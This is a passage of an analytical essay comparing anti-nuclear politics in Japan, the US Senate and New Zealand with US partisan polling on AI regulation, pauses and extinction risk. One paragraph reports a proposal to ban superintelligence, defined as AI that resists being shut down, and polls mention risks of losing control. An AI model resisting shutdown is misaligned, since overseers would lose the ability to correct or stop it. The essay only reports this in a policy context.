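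Hidankyo's board argued about the question for nearly ten hours in August 1963 without settling it. In February 1965 the board abandoned its usual practice of consensus and voted to leave Gensuikyo, then did not meet again for more than a year. At the general assembly in June 1966, Moritaki beat a Gensuikyo director by 26 votes to 16 in the election for chair, and the losing side accepted the result. As a concession to that side, Hidankyo removed from its policy both its support for the test ban treaty and its opposition to tests "by any nation."

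Members then concentrated on a law to compensate survivors and pay for their care, which even the Oita group had continued to support. This kept Hidankyo together but left out a principle that many members thought essential. Survivors in Hiroshima also split, and the city had three survivors' organisations by the end of 1964. Two of them still call themselves Hiroshima Hidankyo, as Kobayashi (2023) reports in *@12 days until Hiroshima Summit*. The national confederation continued to collect survivors' testimony and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024.

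### Joint conferences, and two organisations again

Gensuikyo and Gensuikin held joint world conferences from 1977 to 1985, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. Cooperation made it easier to reach people outside the left. Before a United Nations session on disarmament in June 1982, a liaison council based at the youth federation set out to collect 30 million signatures. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center describes how a member of the federation's delegation to the session hesitated for a month after returning home, then began canvassing in a conservative rural town.

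The two organisations never merged, however, and the joint conferences ended in the mid-1980s. In *日本の原子力政治過程（４）*, Honda (2003) treats the failure as part of a wider realignment on the Japanese left that also included the reorganisation of the unions and the Socialists' hesitant move towards more moderate policies. In 2014 the organisations were still holding separate conferences in Hiroshima. Fujimura (2014) reported in *Nuclear abolition conferences show divisions between anti-nuclear groups* that Gensuikyo concentrated on a convention against nuclear weapons and Gensuikin on giving up nuclear power.

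Little remains of the original argument. In *JCP Shii protests against North Korea's nuclear test* (2006), the Japanese Communist Party condemned a Communist state's test without making excuses for it. The party still objects to the 1963 treaty, which it said legitimised underground tests in *Shii calls on Obama to display initiative in initiating international talks* (2009). But the two organisations are more likely kept apart by having had separate staff, members and annual conferences since the 1960s than by a disagreement over this treaty.

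They do work together on particular campaigns. In November 2025 Hidankyo, Gensuikyo and Gensuikin jointly presented a petition with 3,449,012 signatures asking Japan to join the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to Gensuikyo's *Joint Presentation of 3 Million+ Signatures Urging Japan to Join the TPNW*. That was about a tenth of the number collected in 1954 and 1955. Gensuikin's *被爆81周年原水禁世界大会基調（案）* (2026), a draft keynote for its own conference, still traces the movement's principles to the first world conference in 1955.

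### What the split cost

The split did not make the Japanese public more favourable to nuclear weapons. In a 1975 Asahi Shimbun poll cited by Koike and Wang, 77 per cent supported Japan's three non-nuclear principles, which bar the country from possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them in. But 50 per cent had no interest in the anti-nuclear movement, while 41 per cent were interested. Without a similar poll from before 1963, it is impossible to tell how much of this indifference the split caused. The end of most atmospheric testing would also have made the issue less urgent. Kitanishi mainly regretted that ordinary citizens were no longer involved.

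Koike and Wang go further and argue that the movement's self-destruction helps explain why Japan contributed so little to the UN ban treaty adopted in 2017. The American alliance is a simpler explanation. Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and even in 1954, when the movement was united, the foreign minister would not ask the United States to stop its tests. A united movement might have put more pressure on later governments, but it would still have had to persuade them to change their defence policy.

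Local support for disarmament continued despite the national split. *Hibakusha Appeal, to promote nuclear weapons ban treaty* (Tanaka, 2018) reports that by January 2018 the leaders of 976 local governments, 54.6 per cent of the total, had backed an appeal begun by Hidankyo for all countries to join the ban treaty. Many of these leaders must have worked with conservative councillors, and they could sign an appeal from survivors without choosing between Gensuikyo and Gensuikin. Gensuikyo's *日本国憲法９条と非核三原則を守ろう* (2026), a leaflet attacking the conservative government of Sanae Takaichi, cites an August 2025 poll in which 80 per cent of people wanted to keep the three non-nuclear principles.

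## Whether a party label stopped arms control

Japanese campaigners mostly had to persuade conservative governments that relied on the American alliance, while Americans who want an arms treaty usually need the support of senators from both parties. The Constitution lets a president make a treaty only if "two thirds of the senators present concur". Since one party rarely holds that many seats, the other can usually block a treaty if its members vote together.

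If all 100 senators are present, a treaty needs 67 votes:

votes needed from the other party = 67 − votes from the president's own party

A president whose party has 53 seats and votes together needs 14 of the other 47 senators, or 30 per cent, to approve a treaty. If five of the president's own senators defect, the number rises to 19, or 40 per cent. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, so an opposition party with 47 seats can do it even if 13 of its members support the president.

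A treaty can get the two-thirds vote it needs in the Senate without equal support from both parties. If all 53 senators from one party and 14 of the other party's 47 voted for it, it would pass despite a party gap of 70 points. The Freeze resolutions of the 1980s needed only ordinary majorities because they were not treaties, but a freeze treaty with the Soviet Union would have needed two-thirds.

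Presidents can sometimes avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require by asking both houses of Congress for ordinary majorities instead. Richard Nixon did this in 1972 with a five-year limit on missile construction, which passed 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, expect Democratic presidents to have more reason to avoid treaties as the parties move apart.

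### Four votes in the Senate

The table compares four nuclear treaties. The percentages cover only senators who voted yes or no. The percentages for the first three votes come from Kreps and colleagues. The 2010 percentages come from the roll call in ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* and count two independents as Democrats.

| Treaty and year of vote | President who signed it | Result | Votes needed | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Party gap |
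|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 66 | 83% | 76% | 7 points |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 66 | 98% | 91% | 7 points |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 67 | 100% | 7% | 93 points |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 65 | 100% | 33% | 67 points |

In 1963 a senator's party was a poor guide to their vote on the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. Democrats held about two-thirds of the seats, but about one in six of them voted no, so President Kennedy needed Republican votes to reach the two-thirds required for ratification. A history blog's account, *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, notes that the Democrats had a large conservative wing, mostly from the South, while the Republicans had a liberal wing that was stronger in the Senate than in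 the House. Time reported that only the size of the majority was in serious doubt.

The 1987 treaty, which the Senate approved in May 1988, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their land-based missiles of intermediate range. Only four Republicans and one Democrat voted against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Their leader, the Republican Jesse Helms, had tried to change the treaty's text, but none of the ten proposed amendments won more than 26 votes, the newspaper reported in *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. Reagan had won an election less than four years earlier against a Democrat who supported the Freeze, but the Freeze's party label had evidently not spread to arms control in general.

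Party division explains much more about the Senate's 1999 rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. President Clinton had signed the treaty, which banned all nuclear test explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. Even with the support of all 45 Democrats, it would have needed 22 of the 55 Republicans, and it got four. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* notes that this was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly 80 years earlier.

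But the treaty might have failed even if the vote had been less partisan. Forty-four Democrats voted for it, and Robert Byrd, the party's senior member, voted "present". If a third of Republicans had also voted for it, as happened with New START, it would have had 62 votes, five fewer than it needed.

We also can't tell from the party breakdown why Republicans opposed this treaty after approving Reagan's. They argued that nobody could verify a complete test ban and that it might weaken the American arsenal, according to a news report kept by the Federation of American Scientists (1999). The same report describes a mistake by the White House and its allies, who had spent years demanding a vote that Republicans suddenly agreed to hold. Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, attributes the defeat more to such miscalculations, deep party divisions and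 many senators' failure to understand the main issues than to the treaty itself. Kimball campaigned for the treaty, so he had reason to play down objections to its contents, but a better-prepared campaign could at least have spent more time answering them.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 strategic warheads each. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes. Democrats and independents provided 58, so at least seven Republicans had to support it. Thirteen did, defying their leaders, according to Brookings. If Republicans had supported it at the same rate as the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, only three would have voted for it and it would have failed.

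The vote on New START was close even though the military leadership and almost all the living former Republican secretaries of state and defence supported the treaty. The Moscow Treaty, which President George W. Bush signed in 2002, had made similar cuts, to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. The Democrat John Kerry strongly criticised its lack of an inspection system of its own, yet the Senate approved it by 95 votes to 0. New START contained new inspection rules, and by some counts its cuts were smaller, because it treated each bomber as one warhead however many it carried.

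Some of the difference came from events abroad, because Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008 made an agreement with Moscow look less safe. Republicans also worried that New START might restrict missile defence and that it did not cover short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had about ten times as many as the United States. But these objections probably would not have produced 26 votes against a Republican president's treaty. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia in Obama's White House, told Kreps that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, whereas many did not believe Obama had got the best possible deal.

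### Why hawks can make peace more cheaply

According to an old saying in American politics, only Nixon could go to China. Nixon had a long record as an anti-Communist, so few people could accuse him of being naive about Communism when he visited Beijing in 1972. The saying implies that a hawk, a politician known for favouring military strength, can make peace with less political risk than a dove, who prefers diplomacy and lower military spending.

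*The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models cooperation between two distrustful countries as a two-round game in which neither knows at first what the other wants. A country that cooperates in the first round may lose out if the other does not, but it cannot find out whether cooperation is possible without trying. If the attempt fails, voters at home can easily blame a dovish leader for wanting peace too much, but that criticism is less convincing against a leader with a hawkish record.

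Kreps and colleagues later developed a model of the same difficulty in the Senate. They measure how good a situation is for a politician with this formula:

value = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and f is the adversary's share. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second represents the country's influence abroad, which depends on its military effort relative to the adversary's. Hawks care more about that influence, so they have a higher g.

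Suppose the United States spends 15 per cent of its resources on the military and its adversary spends 10 per cent. A treaty would cut these shares to 10 and 5 per cent. If we give a dove a g of 0.4 and a hawk a g of 0.9, the formula produces these results (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
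| Hawk | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

The hawk and the dove both prefer a treaty that the adversary obeys. But the dove would rather have a treaty that the adversary breaks than no treaty, because the dove wants to cut spending anyway. The hawk would be worse off if the adversary cheated, and so would sign only if cheating seemed unlikely. Most senators know less than the president about the adversary, so they can treat a hawk's signature as much stronger evidence than a dove's that the agreement is safe.

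Senators can also take advice from a colleague who knows the subject. Lawton Chiles, a Democrat, said of an arms treaty in 1979, "It hurts your head", and explained that most senators looked for somebody they could trust. A dovish president therefore needs the support of a hawkish expert, who can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession a ratification premium. The expert's support is still informative even if everyone knows what the expert got in return, because the expert would have demanded more to support an unsafe treaty.

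In 1979 President Jimmy Carter needed Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, to support SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Carter had proposed raising the defence budget by 3 per cent a year after inflation, but Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4 to 5 per cent. On 12 December Carter announced an increase of about 4 per cent, close to what they wanted. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on ratification. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the treaty whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved it if it had voted in August.

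Obama paid a much larger premium for New START. In May 2010 he promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons, partly to win over Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had led opposition to the test ban in 1999. Republicans gained six Senate seats that November, and a Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". Obama raised the total to about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl still opposed a quick vote, so the administration turned to another Republican, Bob Corker, who supported the treaty.

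Nixon also promised more weapons, including a new submarine and a bomber, to win support for his agreements in 1972. However, his adviser Henry Kissinger later said that the administration was determined to build them anyway. It is therefore hard to measure how much more a president with a dovish reputation has to concede, because whether a promise is a concession depends on what the president privately wanted. Obama, too, accepted that some modernisation was necessary. Kreps and colleagues also found that Republican presidents' treaties won larger majorities, but that Democratic presidents did not ratify a significantly smaller share of theirs. Presidents with a dovish reputation seem to have to concede more to get a treaty ratified, but they can still succeed.

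Survey experiments can test the theory more directly because researchers can keep the peace offer the same and change only the leader. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) asked Americans to judge a fictional president's policy towards a foreign rival, and randomly varied whether the president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove. They found that hawks lost less public support than doves for starting a reconciliation, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and tended to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

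These experiments support the idea that voters react differently to hawks, but don't show that such reactions decide votes on treaties. People in an experiment have just read about the peace offer, while most voters know little about real ones. In a December 2010 Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues, 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START. Senators who opposed the treaty ran little risk of losing votes, even though most of the public supported it.

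A hawk may also find it harder to convince the other country that an offer is sincere. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) notes that research has concentrated on hawks' advantages in making peace, but a government that has heard a leader's threats for years has reason to wonder whether an offer is a trick. This would apply to any hawkish president negotiating with a rival, including Donald Trump in his talks about AI with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

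### What Reagan's treaty says about the Freeze

Reagan fits the theory well. He had opposed earlier arms agreements and campaigned against the Freeze, so when he signed the missile treaty in December 1987, few people could accuse him of being soft on the Soviet Union. Democrats had been asking for such agreements and had no good reason to reject one just because a Republican had signed it. After the vote, Reagan thanked the Senate leaders of both parties, in a statement kept by the Reagan Library. Some conservatives were angry, but they had no other president to turn to. Nixon's aides had made the same calculation in 1972, when one observed that the Republican right had "nowhere else to go".

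The treaty shows that a movement with a party label can still get part of what it wants. By 1984 the Freeze was clearly a Democratic cause, but a Republican president agreed to destroy an entire class of nuclear missiles, including the new ones in Europe that protesters had marched against. If Walter Mondale had won in 1984 and negotiated the same treaty, he would probably have had to agree to more military spending to win Republican votes.

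It is much harder to say how far the movement caused the treaty. In November 1981, before the Freeze reached Congress but when protests in Europe were already very large, Reagan proposed that both sides give up these missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the idea then and accepted it only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. A Soviet leader who wanted to reduce military spending might have made the treaty possible without any American protests. The American movement had also become much smaller by the time Reagan signed in 1987, so its pressure was no longer at its strongest.

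Earlier pressure could still have mattered, as Lawrence Wittner argues. The 93-to-5 Senate vote cannot settle this, because senators might have approved a popular president's treaty by the same margin without the Freeze. A movement that relies on a hawk to meet its demands also leaves him to decide which ones to accept. The treaty gave the movement much less than it had asked for, since the United States went on developing long-range nuclear weapons.

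### How party platforms changed with protest

A longer record might show whether parties usually respond to protest. Heaney (2024), in *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020*, compared New York Times coverage of anti-nuclear protest with what the two parties wrote about nuclear weapons in their platforms, the policy documents they issue before presidential elections. He classified the relevant statements in 40 platforms as pro-nuclear, anti-nuclear or neutral. Each platform's score was the number of pro-nuclear statements minus the number of anti-nuclear ones, adjusted for the platform's length.

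Democratic platforms were more anti-nuclear overall, and the 1984 Democratic platform was the most anti-nuclear of all. Heaney's main finding is that more protest coverage in the year before an election was associated with a more anti-nuclear Democratic platform and a more pro-nuclear Republican one. For each extra point on his measure of coverage, the Democratic score was 0.065 points lower and the Republican score was 0.091 points higher. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage, about 38 points, therefore went with a Democratic platform that was 2.5 points more anti-nuclear and a Republican one that was 3.5 points more pro-nuclear.

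Heaney concludes that Democrats may be more responsive to protest. But the Republican change was larger and in the opposite direction, so the result could equally mean that protest drives the parties apart. That would be a serious problem for campaigners who need 67 votes in the Senate.

On arms control alone, however, both parties' platforms expressed more support after years with more protest coverage, and Heaney found no significant difference between the parties in this respect. Republicans wrote most favourably about arms control in 1984, the year Democrats adopted the Freeze. The Republicans may have wanted to reassure voters who feared nuclear war without endorsing the protesters' demands, much as Reagan did in his speeches that year.

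Protest may also respond to the parties. Coverage was higher in the year after a more pro-nuclear Republican platform, but lower after a more pro-nuclear Democratic one. One explanation is that activists saw the Democrats as allies and were less willing to protest against them. Heaney and Fabio Rojas found something similar in the movement against the Iraq war, which gave way to the Democratic Party even though the party had not acted decisively on the movement's demands.

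These are all associations, and Heaney warns against treating them as proof of causation. The study is a conference draft, and he classified every statement himself, without a second person to check the results. It relies on one newspaper, and the search could pick up articles in which a president "protested" against Soviet missiles. It could also pick up demonstrations against nuclear power stations, which were common in the late 1970s. The analysis of how protest followed platforms covers only 19 elections.

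Heaney still advises campaigners not to ignore Republicans, since the country cannot be governed without them. He suspects that protests will not persuade them and suggests working through free-market think tanks instead. The study did not examine think tanks, so this suggestion is a guess.

### New Zealand's conservatives accept a Labour law

In New Zealand, a policy with a clear party label won the other party's acceptance within a few years. Labour, led by David Lange, won the 1984 election after promising to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. In 1985 his government turned away an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons, and the following year the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. Parliament made the ban law in June 1987.

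The conservative National Party had wanted to keep the American alliance and allow the ships to visit. But the ban was popular, and many New Zealanders had come to see it as a sign of their country's independence. In 1990, National announced that it would keep the nuclear-free policy, so people who supported the ban could vote against Labour without putting the policy at risk. National won that year's election by a landslide and left the law in place.

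New Zealand's Labour government had two advantages over American campaigners. It had no nuclear weapons to give up, so opponents could not accuse it of disarming while an enemy stayed armed. It also needed only a simple majority in a single-chamber parliament, so it could pass its anti-nuclear law before the National Party agreed with it. National then had to decide whether to repeal a popular law. An American president has to win over senators from the other party before a treaty can take effect, and those senators can oppose it without taking away something voters already have.

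## What Republican and Democratic voters think about AI

Most Republican voters tell pollsters that they want limits on AI, which should make voting for limits less politically risky for Republican senators. In 2025 and 2026, polls by universities and campaign groups repeatedly found that majorities of both parties favoured regulating AI. Republicans and Democrats usually differed little when asked about worry or safety rules in general, but they differed more when asked about the government's performance, competition with China, data centres or the companies that build AI.

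### Worry about AI and its pace

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, the figures were 50 per cent for Republicans and 51 per cent for Democrats. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

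Republican concern fell by 9 points in those two years. Democratic concern had been rising since 2021, when it was 31 per cent. Three-quarters of that rise had happened by 2023, while Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, so the increase cannot simply have been a reaction to Donald Trump's support for the industry.

The University of Wisconsin surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and also found little difference between the parties. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.7 per cent of Democrats and 47.0 per cent of Republicans rated AI as highly risky for society. Age made more difference than party, with 57.4 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 giving that rating, compared with 44.1 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

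The parties may have been equally concerned about AI in 2025 only because Democrats were overtaking Republicans. *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, found that 61 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October poll by the progressive group Navigator Research, found that 46 per cent of Democrats and 34 per cent of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful. Democrats were more worried in both polls, but the questions differ from Pew's, so the results cannot prove that the trend continued.

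Polls differ on the size of the party gap over the pace of AI. In an Economist/YouGov poll from the end of May 2026, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). In a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

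Democrats gave similar answers in the two polls, so most of the difference is among Republicans. Trump had attacked calls to slow AI down shortly before the September poll, and some of his supporters may have followed him. But the pollsters used different questions and samples, and overall public opinion had changed little. The share of Americans who said AI was advancing too quickly was 63 per cent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64 per cent in September, according to AP-NORC. A Fox News poll early in the year found that 6 in 10 registered voters held this view, with Democrats more likely to do so than Republicans.

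### Support for regulation

Pollsters have asked about regulation in several ways. A Vanderbilt University poll, reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, asked whether people favoured regulating AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. The AI Policy Institute asked whether safety reviews of the most advanced models should be voluntary or required. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount.

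The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had respondents read arguments for and against each proposal before giving their views in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Experts on both sides had checked the arguments. Between 59 and 69 per cent of respondents found the arguments against testing and auditing AI convincing, but large majorities still supported both.

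| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI programs that make important decisions about people should pass a government test before use | Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025, 1,202 adults | 81% | 84% | 3 points |
| Favour regulating AI | Vanderbilt in Axios, February 2026, 1,032 adults | 56% | 61% | 5 points |
| AI should be strictly regulated | Rutgers, July–August 2026, 5,154 adults | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
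| Safety review of the most advanced models should be required | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | 80% | 58% | 22 points |

Every answer in the table has majority support in both parties. The two widest gaps come from questions where people compare the rules they want with what the government is doing now. With a Republican president in office, a Republican who wants strict rules may be reluctant to say the government has done too little. The small Republican lead in the Vanderbilt poll could easily be due to chance.

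Voters of both parties also oppose preemption, meaning federal law or action that stops states from enforcing their own AI rules. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters three options, only 16 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans said states should not be allowed to regulate AI. About half of each party would let states regulate it until Congress passes a law.

### Danger to humanity

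The number of Americans who fear that AI could destroy humanity depends heavily on the question. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from the same month in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll by The Argument, a political magazine, in which only 27 per cent thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

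These results are consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could be concerned about it and call it a real possibility without thinking it likely. Campaigners who quote the 73 per cent figure as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe would be wrong by a wide margin.

In an AI Policy Institute poll, 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. But respondents could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and the question included no argument against the statement. A companion question on whether Congress should address the risk included the claim that there was "a serious risk of losing control".

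Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. This result supports rules on how people use AI at least as much as it supports a pause, which campaigners usually justify by the danger of losing control of AI systems.

### A pause or ban on more capable systems

Support for an AI pause depends even more on which alternative pollsters offer. In three questions, the AI Policy Institute compared a ban, mandatory safety rules that it called guardrails, and no regulation of AI systems. The ban was effectively a pause, since it would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones until research had proved them safe.

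| Choice offered | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% none | 73% ban, 11% none | 56% ban, 24% none |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% none | 82% guardrails, 7% none | 77% guardrails, 9% none |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails | 26% ban, 64% guardrails | 18% ban, 69% guardrails |

A majority in each party prefers a pause to no regulation, but at most a third of the people who chose the ban over no regulation also chose it over guardrails (21 divided by 63). The rest preferred guardrails or were unsure. Politicians who want to satisfy most supporters of a pause could therefore offer milder rules, much as members of Congress did with the Freeze.

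Other polls fit this pattern. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asked about a pause without offering other rules as alternatives. In its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. Quinnipiac gave people four options on the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

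The progressive pollster Data for Progress found that more than two-thirds of likely voters supported a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to a September 2026 report in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The proposal would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and resists being shut down, and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules. People who liked only one part may still have supported the whole proposal.

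Advocacy groups can influence poll results even with an unbiased sample, because they decide what to ask and which results to emphasise. The AI Policy Institute did publish the question on which a ban lost badly, but its summary of the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calls partisan differences "negligible". That is reasonable for the choice between guardrails and no regulation, where the party gap was 5 points, but misleading for the choice between a ban and no regulation, where the gap was 17.

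### Where the parties disagree

In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. More Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, at 54 per cent compared with about a third of Republicans. Voters who want AI regulated can therefore disagree about who should do it, and a proposal for an international regulator would probably appeal more to Democrats.

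Much of this gap may reflect what people think of the president. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump of regulating AI. Seventy-three per cent of Democrats answered "better", compared with 8 per cent of Republicans, a gap of 65 points. In the same survey, the parties differed by only 24 points on whether the government had done too little. The two questions measured different things, but naming two rival politicians can make AI look almost as partisan as the economy, where the same comparison produced a 75-point gap.

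Republicans were less sure about Trump's own record on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 40 per cent of Republicans approved of his AI policy, 18 per cent disapproved and 42 per cent were unsure. Among Democrats, 4 per cent approved. But most voters in both parties put safety ahead of innovation, including 80 per cent of Democrats and 73 per cent of Republicans. Many Republicans evidently did not know that Trump's priorities differed from theirs, since 28 per cent thought he put safety first and 30 per cent were unsure.

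#### China

Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to think it important that the United States lead the world in AI. In June 2026, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called this extremely or very important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults. The gap is a problem for pause campaigns because opponents can argue that a pause would let China overtake the United States.

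Questions that mention China produce very different results depending on how they describe the choice. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. But respondents to the Politico poll were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind. The Fox wording made caution sound sensible without spelling out its possible downside, as Politico's did. An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, measured this effect by asking the same question twice. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 per cent, after people had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader.

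In the 1980s, support for the Freeze fell sharply when pollsters told respondents that the Soviet Union would gain an advantage. An AI agreement with China would face a similar difficulty. In the same conservative poll, 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI. After the AI Policy Institute presented arguments for and against shared international safety standards, 55 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans favoured them. But in the Maryland survey, 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats wanted a treaty banning weapons that can use AI to fire without human control.

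#### Data centres and AI companies

Opposition to data centres is common in both parties but stronger among Democrats. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 69 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area. Their opposition does not mean that they wanted to stop AI, and some evidently wanted better terms. When the AI Policy Institute offered the option of data centres combined with AI guardrails and job protections, only 44 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans still preferred to have none.

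The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' views of some AI companies has widened quickly. In the Axios Harris poll, which scores the reputations of well-known American companies, ChatGPT's maker OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. The difference also widened for Nvidia and Meta. It was only 1 point for Anthropic, an AI company that had publicly refused the Trump administration's demands to remove safeguards from its technology. A company's relationship with the president may therefore affect its reputation more than its work on AI does, although one exception is weak evidence.

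Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a large share of Republicans must distrust them.

### Whether the gap is growing

The best evidence on what Republican and Democratic voters think about AI comes from pollsters who repeat their questions, because comparing different polls is a poor method. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July.

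| Answer | Democrats, spring and summer | Republicans, spring and summer | Party gap, spring and summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77%, then 80% | 53%, then 58% | 24, then 22 points |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57%, then 69% | 39%, then 54% | 18, then 15 points |
| AI will have a negative impact on the United States | 45%, then 41% | 38%, then 36% | 7, then 5 points |

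None of the gaps between the parties grew. The small decreases are probably due to chance, because the 22-point gap on regulation has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points after accounting for weighting. Opposition to data centres rose in both parties, by too much to be explained by chance. But four months is a short period, and the second wave ended before September's public argument over slowing AI down.

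In the Rutgers surveys, which cover nearly two years, Republicans overtook Democrats in their confidence that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans. The Democratic lead of 11 points had become a Republican lead of 12, a shift of 23 points. Overall confidence stayed at about 46 per cent.

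Trump replaced Biden between the two surveys. Zaller found that Democrats and Republicans swapped positions on the budget deficit when the presidency changed parties, so the change of president may also explain some of the shift in opinion on AI. Rutgers interviewed different online volunteers each time and adjusted the samples to resemble the population. Its exact percentages are therefore less certain than Annenberg's, but Pew and Axios Harris also found that Republicans became more favourable to AI or its companies relative to Democrats.

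This change in feeling has not yet turned Republicans against regulation. In the same 2026 survey that recorded the reversal, Rutgers found that majorities of both parties favoured strict rules. In the Maryland surveys, overall support for government tests was 81 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025. A Republican who has come to like AI may still want the government to test it, just as most people want medicines tested. Support for a pause seems more likely to fall, because a pause is harder to justify to someone who expects the next system to be useful.

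### Which party voters trust on AI

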